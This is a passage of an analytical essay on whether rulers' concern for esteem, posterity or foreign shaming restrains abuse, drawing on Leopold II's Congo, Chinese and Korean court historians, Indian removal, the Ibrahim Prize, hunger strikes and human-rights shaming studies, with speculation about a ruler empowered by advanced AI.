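In 1896 Leopold responded by appointing six missionaries to a Commission for the Protection of the Natives. The British press welcomed it. But none of the members lived in the main rubber districts, they had no money to travel, their only power was to inform the authorities, and they met only twice. In a clear case of cosmetic satisfaction, the commission improved Leopold's reputation for several years but did little for the Congolese.

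The trade figures were harder to disguise. Edmund Morel, a clerk at the Liverpool company that shipped the Congo's cargo, noticed in the late 1890s that ships arrived full of rubber and ivory and returned with little except guns and ammunition. Almost nothing sent back could have paid for the rubber, so he concluded that people were being forced to produce it. He left his job and spent the next decade campaigning. In 1903 the House of Commons called on the British government to act, and in early 1904 the government published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, who had interviewed victims. Morel then founded the Congo Reform Association.

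Under British pressure, Leopold appointed three judges in 1904 to investigate, and he may have expected them to clear him. They collected hundreds of statements, many from Congolese witnesses, and in 1905 confirmed the main charges. This time Leopold could not dismiss his accusers as jealous foreigners, since he had picked the judges himself. Still, Belgium did not annex the Congo until 1908, 18 years after Williams's letter, and the killing had continued for most of that time.

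Leopold's wish to look humane led him to create the commission of 1896 and probably made it awkward for him to refuse a real inquiry in 1904, but it never led him to give up the rubber quotas. Foreign governments had more effect. Britain could dispute his title to the Congo, which rested on promises he had made to other powers, and American pressure grew after 1906. Belgian politicians also feared for their country's reputation and its relations with Britain.

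Money mostly delayed reform. Rubber profits gave Leopold a reason to keep the Congo and paid for a press campaign in his defense, while Belgian politicians worried about taking over its debts. In the final settlement, Belgium assumed those debts, promised 45.5 million francs to finish Leopold's building projects, and granted him another 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices on behalf of the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita adds that Leopold gave way only once people knew he was dying, when his associates could no longer count on him for rewards.

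Annexation improved conditions but did not end forced labor, and Britain did not recognize the annexation until 1913. One campaign also cannot show how often exposure works, which is a question the statistical studies of shaming address. The Congo campaign relied on people whom Leopold's system needed or had to tolerate, such as shipping clerks, missionaries, consuls and judges. A ruler with automated ships and soldiers would have fewer such witnesses.

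### The same king in two countries

While his agents were terrorizing the Congo, Leopold was a fairly progressive king of Belgium. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he backed a large road and railway building program to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned factory work for children under 12 and limited older children to 12 hours a day.

Bueno de Mesquita calls this contrast a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at once. He explains it with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards. A leader with a large one cannot afford to pay everybody, so he has to provide things that benefit the whole country, such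 as good roads and safe streets. In Belgium Leopold worked with governments that depended on elections and parliament, but in the Congo he needed only the support of the men with guns. In the popular version of the argument, adapted from a 2009 book, Bueno de Mesquita says that a leader's performance depends on how many people he has to keep happy.

The experiment is less perfect than Bueno de Mesquita suggests. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote at the start of the reign, and most of the factory workers whom the new laws protected could not. But they could strike and riot, and did so on a large scale in 1886. Their protection may owe more to this leverage than to elections. Parliament also deserves some of the credit that he gives the king. Belgium was also rich and industrial, and Leopold lived there but never visited the Congo.

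Racism is another obvious difference. To test whether it explains the contrast, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the independent Congo from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but he also relied on a small coalition, stole on a huge scale and killed many of his subjects. A ruler therefore does not have to be racist to plunder the Congo, though racism probably still made Leopold's agents crueler and helped Europeans ignore what they did.

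Leopold wanted to look benevolent in both Belgium and the Congo, so a wish for esteem cannot explain why he behaved so differently in each. Belgians could see whether he had built a railway at home, but for years most relied on what he told them about the Congo. In Belgium he also faced people who could obstruct him, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of their power from the effect of their seeing what he did.

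### Unequal power or greed for rubber

The optimist and the opponent in the 2026 debate about all-powerful rulers both cited Leopold. The opponent argued that Leopold's two reigns prove that abuse depends mostly on how much more powerful the ruler is than the ruled. He compared Leopold to a department head who bullies the junior clerk more than the senior one. The optimist blamed greed, since Leopold's men tortured people to get rubber, and argued that a ruler with a superintelligence could get anything he wanted without their labor.

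These explanations are compatible. Leopold's power over the Congolese meant nobody there could stop him, and the price of rubber gave him a reason to hurt them. A ruler whose machines did all the work would have even more power than Leopold but much less reason to force people to work. The Congo is therefore good evidence of what happens when a ruler can profit from exploiting helpless people, but weak evidence that a ruler would torture people he had no use for.

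The opponent conceded this and turned to Native Americans, whom settlers mistreated for their land rather than their labor. The optimist replied that this was also greed. But this kind of greed does not depend on needing anyone's work. A ruler with robots might still feel it, because people who produce nothing still occupy land and use water and energy.

The optimist also has to explain why Leopold was so greedy. He was already rich, and he spent much of the profit from the Congo's rubber on monuments, parks and palaces in Belgium, where people called him the Builder King. His desire for esteem failed to protect the Congolese and gave him another reason to exploit them, because the profit helped him win the admiration of Belgians, whose opinion he valued more than theirs.

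Selectorate theory predicts little about a ruler who needs no coalition. It assumes that leaders want first to stay in power and then to control as much money as possible. A ruler with loyal machines would have achieved both, and what he did next would depend on what else he wanted. Bueno de Mesquita allows that an autocrat with money to spare can do good works, as he says Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China did. He considers it risky to rely on this, because few autocrats seem public-spirited, and some who were, such as Mao Zedong, had disastrous ideas about how to help.

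## Posterity as the judge: court historians and leaders' legacies

Voltaire could stop praising Catherine, and Richard Temple's superiors could end his career, but posterity can do nothing to a living ruler. A ruler who wants its approval therefore mostly wants it for its own sake, and could still want it after no longer needing anyone alive.

Rulers don't always want posterity's esteem for its own sake. A king may want a good name because it will help his children keep the throne, and a president may simply enjoy hearing that history will admire him. A ruler also has to imagine posterity, and he can easily imagine people who share his taste for conquest. Future people's actual opinion of him will depend on the records that reach them, which he may be able to control. Governments in China and Korea tried to limit that control.

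### How court historians worked

By the Tang dynasty (618–907), Chinese officials attended the emperor at court and wrote down what he said and did in the Diaries of Activity and Repose. Other officials combined these diaries with government papers. After the emperor died, a committee used this material to compile the Veritable Records of his reign. When the dynasty fell, the next one used the Veritable Records to write an official history of it. The new historians had no reason to flatter dead emperors, but they had their own bias, because the new dynasty had to explain why the old one deserved to lose power.

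The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, made its historians more independent. Eight junior officials took turns attending and recording the king's meetings. They also kept private notes at home, with their opinions of the king and his ministers. Custom forbade the king to read these drafts. After he died, a temporary office collected them, compiled the history and washed the ink off the drafts, which made it harder to trace a criticism to its author. The government kept copies of the history in several towns, and only the Jeonju copy survived the Japanese invasion of 1592.

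In 839 the Tang emperor Wenzong began to read the court diary. According to an account translated in Taiwan Today, Wei Mo, the official in charge, objected that if emperors inspected historians' accounts, the historians would have to distort them, and later generations would have no reason to believe them. An emperor who wanted posterity to believe good things about him therefore had a reason not to read the diary. Wenzong stopped reading, though he pointed out that an earlier official had let him look.

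### How Taizong corrected his record

Two centuries earlier, Emperor Taizong had more reason to worry about how he would be remembered. In 626 he killed two of his brothers, including the heir to the throne, and soon afterward his father abdicated in his favor. Years later he asked Chu Suiliang, the official who kept his diary, to let him read it. Chu replied that he had never heard of an emperor reading his own diary. Taizong asked whether Chu would record his faults too, and Chu said it was his duty. Another official added that even if Chu left them out, everyone in the empire would remember them.

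Taizong then asked his chief minister, Fang Xuanling, who supervised the historians, and in 643 Fang gave him an edited history. It described the killings vaguely, and Taizong told the historians to write about them openly. He excused the killings by comparing himself to the Duke of Zhou, an ancient hero who had executed a rebellious brother to save the state. Modern historians suspect that the record also makes Taizong's father and elder brother look less capable than they were.

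Taizong became one of the most admired emperors in Chinese history. The official histories report that during a famine early in his reign, he used palace treasure to buy back children whose parents had sold them. He may have governed more carefully because he had a crime to live down. If so, his concern for his reputation helped some very poor people. But he also needed peasants to pay taxes and serve in his armies, and much of the evidence of his goodness comes from records that his own ministers edited.

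### Taejong's fall and Yeonsangun's purge

King Taejong of Joseon, who reigned from 1400 to 1418, fell from his horse while hunting deer in 1404. He was not hurt, but he looked around and said that the historian must not find out. The historian recorded both the fall and the king's attempt to hide it. A few years earlier, Taejong had tried to keep historians out of the hall where he held informal meetings, and he had banished one who spied on him.

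No historian could take Taejong's throne, so his anxiety suggests that he cared about his reputation for its own sake. But he was anxious about a moment of clumsiness, and the historians' presence did not stop him from killing people he considered a threat. He had reached the throne after his men killed two of his half-brothers, and as king he drove four of his wife's brothers to their deaths. World History Encyclopedia's *Taejong of Joseon* calls him effective but says that his violence set a dangerous precedent. *King Taejong as a Statesman* is more favorable and credits him with establishing formal ways for officials to criticize the king and for subjects to appeal to him directly.

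Taejong's son Sejong asked twice to read the history of his father's reign. Ministers told him that later kings would follow his example and historians would become afraid to write, and he gave up both times. This is good evidence that the custom could restrain a powerful king, at least where the records were concerned.

It did not restrain Yeonsangun, who became king in 1494. While officials were compiling the history of his father's reign, one of them found that a historian named Kim Il-son had included an essay by his late teacher, Kim Jong-jik. The essay mourned an ancient Chinese ruler whom a usurper had murdered. Kim Il-son's enemies told the king it was really about his great-grandfather Sejo, who had taken the throne from a young nephew and had him killed. In 1498 Yeonsangun demanded the relevant drafts, and officials gave him extracts. He had Kim Il-son and several others executed,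 banished many more, and ordered the dead teacher's body dug up and beheaded.

Kim's drafts also described misconduct by the official who raised the alarm, which gave that official a personal motive. Historians therefore had to fear powerful ministers as well as the king.

Yeonsangun remarked in 1506 that history was the only thing a king feared. He should also have feared his own officials, who used soldiers to overthrow him that year, before the history of his reign had been written. The new government compiled that history, which portrays him as a monster, and it had every reason to portray him that way.

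### Whether the records restrained anyone

Kings' quarrels with historians over their records are good evidence that kings cared about those records. It is much harder to show that this concern led them to treat ordinary people better. The stories come from historians, who had reason to celebrate brave colleagues. Kings who had court historians also had ministers who criticized them openly and peasants whose taxes they needed, so nobody can isolate the historians' effect.

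Confucian historians counted famine and heavy taxes against a ruler, so a ruler who wanted their praise had a reason to feed people. Yet Ming and Qing emperors were both judged this way, and only the Qing built up large state granaries. The prospect of a historian's verdict evidently did not by itself determine how much grain hungry people received.

Some rulers had the histories rewritten in their favor. The Ming emperor Yongle, who took the throne from his nephew in 1402, had the Veritable Records of his father's reign rewritten twice to make himself look like a more legitimate heir. In seventeenth-century Korea, political factions also wrote new versions of past reigns, but they kept the originals, so later readers could compare the two.

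### Henry Knox's future historian

The kings of Joseon needed the people they ruled, but the United States had little use for the labor of Native Americans and wanted their land. Henry Knox, who was responsible for relations with them as the first secretary of war, warned President George Washington in 1789 that taking the land by force would stain the nation's character with blood and injustice, a harm that could not be measured in money.

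Knox returned to the subject in a report of December 29, 1794, excerpted in *Peaceful policy towards the Indians* (Papers of the War Department). He wrote that American settlement had been more destructive to native people than the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and that a future historian might describe the causes "in sable colors". He thought that because the United States was more powerful, it had a responsibility to treat native people with kindness.

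He had other reasons for wanting peace. Papers of the War Department's *General Statement of Indian Policy* describes a letter of January 1790 in which he concluded that diplomacy would cost much less than war. In 1791 an alliance of Native nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. In the longer excerpt from his 1794 report in Teaching American History's *Report on Indian Affairs*, he lists men and money alongside reputation as things the country would risk in a war. He also excused his own government, writing that nobody could properly blame it for the destruction so far. Still, he took reputation seriously. Papers of the War Department's *Consideration of Public Opinion and U.S. Reputation in Possible Indian War* reproduces a paper warning that continued war would inevitably destroy the tribes, and that the country's future honor depended on avoiding this.

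Knox's concern had some effect on policy. Washington's government made treaties with Native nations, and a 1790 law prohibited buying Native land without a federal treaty. But settlers kept moving onto the land, and the government seldom removed them. The settlers could vote, which gave them a power over the government that the future historian Knox worried about did not have.

By 1830 most of the Native nations east of the Mississippi were too weak to fight a major war, so Knox's practical arguments for peace had lost much of their force. That year Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let President Andrew Jackson offer them land in the West in exchange for their homes. The House approved it by only 102 votes to 97. The exchanges were voluntary on paper, but in 1838 the army rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees under a treaty that only a small minority of them had accepted.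 Around 4,000 of the 16,000 Cherokees probably died in the camps, on the journey west or soon after it, though estimates vary widely. Thousands of Choctaws and Creeks also died because of removal.

Jackson did not expect posterity to condemn him. He told Congress in 1830 that his removal policy was generous and would save the tribes from extinction. In 1838 the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson warned Jackson's successor, Martin Van Buren, that removing the Cherokees would make the nation's name stink to the world. That December Van Buren told Congress that the removal had had the happiest effects, while thousands of Cherokees were still traveling west in the cold.

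For more than a century, Jackson's guess about posterity was mostly right. The government put his portrait on the twenty-dollar bill in 1928, and historians polled in 1948 ranked him the sixth-best president. Scholars now judge him much more harshly because of Indian removal, as Knox foresaw, but their judgment came too late to help the people who were forced west.

Most of the Americans who honored Jackson in the meantime belonged to the society that had gained the land. This is a general weakness of posterity as a judge. If a ruler lets a population die out, it leaves few descendants to speak for it, and the people who grow up in its place may be grateful to him.

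### Paying presidents to leave

Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-British telecommunications billionaire, has tried to give leaders a more immediate reason to care about their legacy. In 2006 he created the Ibrahim Prize for African heads of government who were democratically elected, governed exceptionally well, and left office when their constitutional terms ended. Idris (2023), in *16 years of the Ibrahim prize*, reports that winners receive $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Campbell, in *Yet Again, No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*, notes that they can also apply for another $200,000 a year for their own philanthropy.

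The committee chose a winner in only six of the 18 years to 2024. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2024) counted seven awards, including an honorary one to Nelson Mandela in 2007. The others went to Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, Festus Mogae of Botswana, Pedro Pires of Cape Verde, Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger, who won the 2020 prize. Nobody won for 2021, 2022 or 2023, and the Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced that nobody had won for 2024 either. Ben Yedder (2026), in *Evidence-based guide to quality African leadership*, reports that the prize was still worth $5 million in September 2026 and thinks the foundation's index of how well African countries are governed may be the more effective tool.

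No study appears to have measured whether the Ibrahim Prize changes what leaders do. In *The Ibrahim Prize for Excellence among African Leaders*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel argues that it could matter most to a president in his last lawful term who would like to leave but fears poverty, obscurity or prosecution. He wrote in 2013 that it was too early to look for results, because a president elected in 2007 would not finish two five-year terms until 2017. Of the winners so far, only Issoufou first came to power after the prize was created.

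Africanews' *President Issoufou Mamadou* (2021) contrasts Issoufou with the presidents of Guinea and Ivory Coast, who changed their constitutions to run for third terms. But Issoufou also had reason to fear a coup, since the army had overthrown Niger's previous elected president in 2010 after he extended his own rule. Precedent may matter too. Good Authority cites research by Daniel Posner and Daniel Young, who found ten cases between 1990 and 2015 in which a president's predecessor had stepped down because of a two-term limit, and none of those ten presidents sought a third term. Precedent and fear of a coup could therefore explain much of what the prize rewards.

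Critics have not shown that the prize fails, either. Africa Is Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) notes that African governments changed presidential term limits 47 times between April 2000 and July 2018. But that count begins six years before the prize existed, and some presidents might have stayed longer without the prize. The article's better argument is that $5 million is small compared with what a corrupt president can take in office.

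The political economist Chris Blattman raised a different problem soon after Ibrahim announced the prize. He thought Yoweri Museveni of Uganda had a vision for his country and would not want to hand power to an opponent who might undo his work. A leader's concern for his legacy can be a reason to keep power. Museveni had ruled for about 20 years when Ibrahim created the prize, and he was still president in 2026.

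The prize also doesn't test how leaders would behave for posterity's sake alone, because its committee judges them within three years of their leaving office and pays the winners. Money would mean nothing to a ruler who owned a whole automated economy. Only the honor could tempt him, and he would have to give up his power to win it.

### If the ruler controls every archive

Knox could write about a future historian because he expected there to be one his government did not control. A ruler with advanced AI might store, search and edit nearly every record in his territory, so he would not need to burn books or threaten historians one by one.

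Past rulers had trouble doing this thoroughly. Stalin had former allies removed from photographs and helped edit the history of the Communist Party that Soviet students had to learn. Yet his police kept detailed files on the people they arrested and shot, because a large bureaucracy can hardly work without records. In 1956, three years after Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev used material from those files to denounce him. Khrushchev had helped carry out the purges but now had his own reasons to expose them. A ruler who relied on AI could have it delete such files, and fewer officials would remember what was in them.

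He could also let people know what he had done and teach them to approve of it, much as Taizong did with his brothers' deaths. If he chose what every child learned from an AI tutor, later generations might know that he had let millions of people go hungry and consider it wise. That could satisfy a ruler who only wanted praise, but one who wanted to deserve it would have to wonder whether people whose values he had not chosen would agree.

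Such a ruler could protect himself from temptation by giving sealed copies of the records to people beyond his reach, much as Joseon officials kept copies of their histories in distant towns. If there were several independent rulers, this would be practical, because each could hold the others' records and would have little reason to flatter them. A single ruler of the whole world could give the copies only to an AI system that he had made unable to obey him about the records. He would have to want an honest record before he knew how badly it might reflect on him.

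### If the ruler does not expect to die

Court historians compiled a king's history after he died, and Khrushchev denounced Stalin only after Stalin's death. If medicine kept a ruler alive indefinitely, or if he handed power to a copy of himself or to an AI system that followed his wishes, people might never get the chance to judge him openly. The historians' notes would stay sealed forever, or the ruler would eventually open them himself.

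Posterity would also be a different kind of audience, because people born 300 years into his reign would be his subjects and live on what he provided. If they praised him to his face, he would have as much reason as Xenophon's Hiero to doubt that they meant it. He might also care less about his place in history, if people want to be remembered partly so that something of them survives death.

A long reign has one advantage for a ruler's subjects, because he is more likely to live to see his secrets come out. If some hidden cruelty had a 1 percent chance of exposure each year, a ruler would face about a 33 percent chance over 40 years and a 99 percent chance over 500. This could deter someone who expected to care about his reputation for all that time. But the yearly chance would probably fall as witnesses died and files disappeared, and a ruler who controlled the archives could make the files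 disappear sooner.

A ruler who expected to reign for thousands of years would also have less reason to hurry. A mortal ruler who wants history to remember him as generous has only a few decades to earn that reputation. The long-lived ruler could finish his monuments first and still hope that later generosity would outweigh his early cruelty. Posterity might forgive him, but the people who went hungry in the first century of his reign would have died before he began to help.

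## What shaming rulers achieves

People who suffer under a ruler can try to damage his reputation by protesting while he is alive, and sympathizers abroad can publicize what he does. Such campaigns sometimes help, but it is often hard to tell whether the ruler responded out of shame or out of fear of losing something other than his reputation.

### Winning an opponent over or forcing his hand

Mohandas Gandhi hoped that protesters who accepted suffering without hitting back would change their opponents' hearts. *The Dynamics of Nonviolent Action* recounts that the American writer Richard Gregg compared this to jiu-jitsu. An attacker who expects resistance and meets none loses his moral balance, much as a wrestler stumbles when his opponent suddenly stops pushing back.

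The American political scientist Gene Sharp admired Gandhi but doubted that protest usually worked this way. *The Politics of Gene Sharp* (Martin, 2013) explains that Sharp replaced Gandhi's moral case for nonviolence with a pragmatic one. Sharp called it conversion when an opponent comes to agree with the protesters, and accommodation when he still disagrees but decides giving in is better than continuing the conflict. In nonviolent coercion, the opponent wants to keep refusing but can't, because too many workers, officials or soldiers have stopped cooperating. Sharp later added disintegration, in which the government falls apart, in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*.

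A ruler whose machines did all the work would have little to fear from coercion or disintegration, so his subjects would have to convert him or make him uncomfortable enough to accommodate them. Sharp's *From Dictatorship to Democracy* calls conversion the least likely of these four ways nonviolent struggle produces change, and says that in most conflicts it does not happen on any significant scale. Sharp also thought conversion was harder when the opponent saw the protesters as outside his own moral community.

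Even in one famous case, protesters' suffering may not have changed their opponents' minds. In 1924 and 1925, protesters in Vykom, a town in southern India, demanded that low-caste Hindus have the right to use the roads around a temple. They stood at police barricades for months, sometimes deep in floodwater. Many later accounts said their suffering changed the Brahmins' hearts, but the political scientist Mary Elizabeth King examined the evidence for a 2015 book and found no such change. The campaign ended in a compromise that opened some of the roads to the lower castes and left others closed to them.

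Research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan supports Sharp's emphasis on pressure, although they did not count conversions. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, as did 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan credit the difference mainly to the large numbers of people who joined nonviolent campaigns, which made repression harder to sustain and led soldiers and officials to change sides. Their explanation does not assume that nonviolence makes dictators more sympathetic. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of what protesters could achieve against a ruler who had no soldiers or officials to lose.

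### Orwell's objection

In his 1949 essay "Reflections on Gandhi", George Orwell argued that Gandhi's methods also depended on publicity. He wrote that Gandhi believed in "arousing the world", which works only if the world can hear what is happening. The British had let Gandhi speak and publish. Orwell doubted that Gandhi could have done the same in a country where the regime's opponents vanish at night. Without a free press or a right to assemble, he argued, protesters cannot appeal to outsiders, build a mass movement or even tell their ruler what they want.

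Some people cite a 1943 protest in Berlin as a reply to Orwell. The Gestapo had arrested nearly 2,000 Jews, mostly men with non-Jewish wives, and was holding them in a building on Rosenstrasse. The wives gathered outside for about a week and demanded their husbands back, and the regime released almost all the prisoners. The historian Nathan Stoltzfus credits the protest for the releases, while Wolf Gruner argues that the Gestapo had not planned to deport these men. If Stoltzfus is right, the women succeeded without a free press, but they were non-Jewish Germans, whose morale the regime wanted to protect after its defeat at Stalingrad. Jews without such relatives had nobody to protest for them whose discontent worried the regime.

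### Hunger strikes

Prisoners on hunger strike come closest to people who have nothing to withhold. They usually cannot vote, leave or fight, and the government may not need their work. By refusing food, they threaten to die in a way that others may blame on the government.

The sociologists Stephen Scanlan, Laurie Cooper Stoll and Kimberly Lumm (2008) studied press reports of hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004. They found that about three-quarters of the strikers won at least part of what they asked for, and that strikers died in about 6 percent of cases. The success rate for all hunger strikes is probably lower, because the data exclude strikes that no newspaper reported. Many strikers asked for something small, such as a transfer or better conditions, and many had supporters outside who were marching or voting.

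A government can also stop hunger strikes from forcing it to release prisoners. In July 1909 British officials released Marion Wallace Dunlop, a campaigner for women's right to vote, from prison after she had refused food for 91 hours. By that autumn prison doctors were force-feeding hunger strikers. Force-feeding caused a scandal, but it let the government keep women in prison without letting them die.

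Andrei Sakharov's experience in the Soviet Union fits Orwell's concern. The government had exiled Sakharov, a physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, to the closed city of Gorky. In 1981 he and his wife, Elena Bonner, fasted for 17 days to get their daughter-in-law permission to leave the country, and the government let her go. When he fasted again in 1984 so that Bonner could go abroad for medical treatment, officials isolated him in a hospital and force-fed him. The secret police supplied Western media with film that made him look healthy. Bonner received permission in 1985, after more fasting and a change of Soviet leader. Few other Soviet prisoners were famous enough for foreigners to notice if they went on hunger strike.

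The Irish strike of 1981 was far deadlier. Republican prisoners at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland objected that Britain treated them as ordinary criminals. They demanded the right to wear their own clothes, refuse prison work, associate freely with one another, receive more visits and mail, and regain the time off their sentences they had lost by protesting. Bobby Sands began refusing food on March 1, won election to the British Parliament in April and died on May 5, after 66 days. Nine more men died before the strike ended on October 3. By then, families were asking doctors to save prisoners who lost consciousness.

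Three days later, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland let prisoners wear their own clothes. He also allowed more association and offered to restore half of the lost time to those who obeyed the rules. He did not excuse them from work or recognize them as political prisoners. The prison closed its workshops after a mass escape in 1983, so the prisoners eventually got most of what they wanted without any formal change in status.

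Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher never said that the strikers were right, so her concessions were accommodation at most. Her government also faced much more than embarrassment. Sands had won more than 30,000 votes, riots had followed his death, and the Irish Republican Army was killing soldiers and police officers. Thatcher's need to protect her reputation for firmness among British voters may help explain why she made the concessions only after the strike ended, when they looked less like surrender.

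Turkish prisoners had less success. In 2000 left-wing prisoners began a hunger strike against new prisons that would isolate them in small cells. The campaign lasted until 2007, and more than a hundred people died, including some whom security forces killed while storming the prisons. The government kept the cells but eventually let prisoners spend ten hours a week together in small groups. Like Britain, Turkey had elections and foreign critics, but its strikers had much less support among voters.

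### What happens after foreign criticism

Campaigners often try to shame a government by telling people in other countries about its abuses, as the Congo reformers did with Leopold II. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) was the first global statistical study of whether this works, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Hafner-Burton recorded whether each government was criticized by Amnesty International, by *Newsweek* or *The Economist*, and by the UN's human rights commission. She used regressions to test whether criticism was related to a government's conduct the following year, controlling for its earlier record, wealth, population, wars and form of government.

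Governments did not generally reduce murder, torture and other political terror after criticism. For each additional source of criticism, torture rose by 0.047 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and disappearances rose by 0.029. A country criticized by all three sources would therefore score only about 0.14 points higher for torture than a country criticized by none. Political rights showed signs of improvement, such as fairer elections and more room for opposition parties. In one version of the analysis, each source of criticism reduced abuses of political rights by about 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 6, though the simplest version found no clear change.

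Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government can hold an election more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers also hold an election to satisfy critics, then beat up opposition voters to avoid losing it. In Nigeria, for example, Sani Abacha's dictatorship hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists in 1995, then held local elections, terrorized voters and issued a video that blamed foreign propaganda for the country's bad image.

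Abacha also faced domestic unrest and some foreign sanctions, so wounded pride alone may not explain his reaction. Hafner-Burton got similar results when she took economic sanctions into account. But many of the governments in her study feared revolt, and she thinks criticism sometimes made repression worse by encouraging the opposition. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have that reason to react violently.

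The political scientist Matthew Krain (2012) reported a more hopeful result for the worst crimes. He studied governments that were already committing mass killings between 1976 and 2008, and found that the killing tended to become less severe after criticism from Amnesty International, Western media or the UN commission. Leaders usually plan such killing themselves, so they may be able to reduce it more quickly than they can stop torture in local police stations. But Krain thinks they do so partly to relieve pressure from other states. Most of these governments were also fighting rebels or facing some other threat to their rule, so his result does not show that shame alone saved lives.

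Criticism seems to help more when it adds to other kinds of pressure. *Shaming and blaming*, an OpenGlobalRights article by Amanda Murdie and David Davis, describes their analysis of Reuters stories about human rights organizations. Criticism by these organizations did not improve a government's conduct by itself, but it did when such groups were also active inside the country or when other governments and organizations joined in. Local groups can organize protests and lawsuits, and foreign governments can withhold aid or trade, so both can threaten more than a ruler's reputation.

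### Why the statistics are hard to trust

Studies of shaming have a selection problem, because governments attract criticism by abusing people. Suppose a crackdown is about to raise a country's terror score by two points, and activists speak out after the first arrests. If their criticism prevents half of the increase, the score still rises by one point, and a simple comparison would make the criticism look harmful.

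Countries attract criticism for reasons other than abuse. Of the eleven countries with the worst terror scores in 2000, only three were among Amnesty's ten most frequent targets, which also included Britain and the United States. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this selection by using facts that predict how much criticism a country gets but should not directly affect how it treats people, such as how often it missed UN votes. For terror, these facts predicted criticism too weakly to give a reliable answer. One of them, the size of the armed forces, could also easily affect repression directly.

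The studies can also miss successes. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that the threat of criticism can deter abuse. If a ruler decides not to open fire because he fears an outcry, nobody criticizes him, and the data contain no sign that shaming worked. Snyder (2019), who is skeptical of shaming, calls the evidence mixed and the causes hard to sort out.

A lottery at the United Nations offers a way around the selection problem. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Council drew lots, with some exceptions, to decide when it would review each member state. In a review, other governments question and criticize the state's representatives for three and a half hours in public. A bad review carries no automatic penalty. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, compared what governments did in years with and without a review between 2008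 and 2020:

| What the government did | Years without a review | Years with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Gave political opponents an amnesty | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| Began prosecuting its own officials for abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Created a truth commission to investigate past abuses | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Reviews led governments to free some opponents and charge some officials, but also to avoid inquiries that might uncover more crimes. Schmidt found no effect, good or bad, on torture, political killings or overall respect for human rights. The amnesty result held up best in his stricter tests. If it is right, roughly 480 reviews produced about ten extra amnesties, a small gain worldwide that still mattered greatly to the people released from prison.

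This is some of the best evidence that rulers will do something to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers. At its review in October 2013, Israel announced that it would free a group of Palestinian prisoners that night, and several of its critics praised it. But the release was also part of peace talks the United States had arranged. Governments under review may also worry about aid, trade or domestic opposition, although the lottery makes it unlikely that such pressures happened to be stronger in review years.

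### Criticism from friends and rivals

How rulers respond to criticism may depend on who makes it. The political scientist Rochelle Terman (2023) studied governments' responses to one another's recommendations in these UN reviews. *The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler 2026) reports her finding that governments take criticism more seriously when it comes from their partners. They can dismiss a rival's criticism as an attack. However, a government that accepts a recommendation has only made a promise, so this evidence is more about diplomacy than about changes in people's lives.

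Governments criticize rivals more often and more harshly than friends. Terman writes in Public Seminar that shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to work. A government can gain from condemning a rival even if nothing improves. In *Champions and Pariahs*, a survey experiment in the United States, respondents thought worse of the target and better of the critic when one foreign country criticized another's abuses. Kim (2026) argues in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights Shaming* that principle and domestic politics also influence which governments speak out.

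Foreign criticism can even make a cruel policy popular. In 2009 a Ugandan legislator proposed a bill that, in some versions, punished homosexuality with death. Western governments condemned it, and some suspended aid. Terman thinks the outcry turned the bill into a symbol of national independence and made it hard for President Yoweri Museveni, who had wanted a milder approach, to reject it. He signed a version without the death penalty in 2014. A court struck it down that year because too few legislators had been present for the vote, but in 2023 Museveni signed another law that allows the death penalty in some cases. A ruler who, unlike Museveni, had no voters or legislators to please might have less reason to defy foreign critics.

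The United States had more influence when it criticized Saudi Arabia over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents in 2018. Reviewing Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Aloisi (2024) reports that Terman credits American criticism with the release of some dissidents and thinks more pressure could have won more reforms. But Saudi Arabia relied on American weapons and protection. An ally's criticism matters partly because the ally can stop helping, so it is hard to know how much Saudi leaders cared about American esteem for its own sake.

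A defiant government may still spare the person its critics are defending. Iran denounced the campaign for Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom a court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery, but released her in 2014. Activists in Nigeria asked foreigners to stop campaigning for Amina Lawal, who faced the same punishment, because the campaign spread false information and provoked retaliation against local groups. Her lawyers persuaded an Islamic appeals court to overturn the sentence in 2003.

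### Who pays for the criticism

A ruler who dislikes bad publicity can punish the people who supply it. UN human rights experts accept complaints from anyone and write to governments about them. The letters name the people and organizations involved, and the UN later publishes them. Steinert and Smidt (2025) studied what happened after such letters between 2011 and 2022. Rising repression might lead to more letters, so they used turnover among the experts to isolate the letters' effect. New experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, whatever is happening in any one country.

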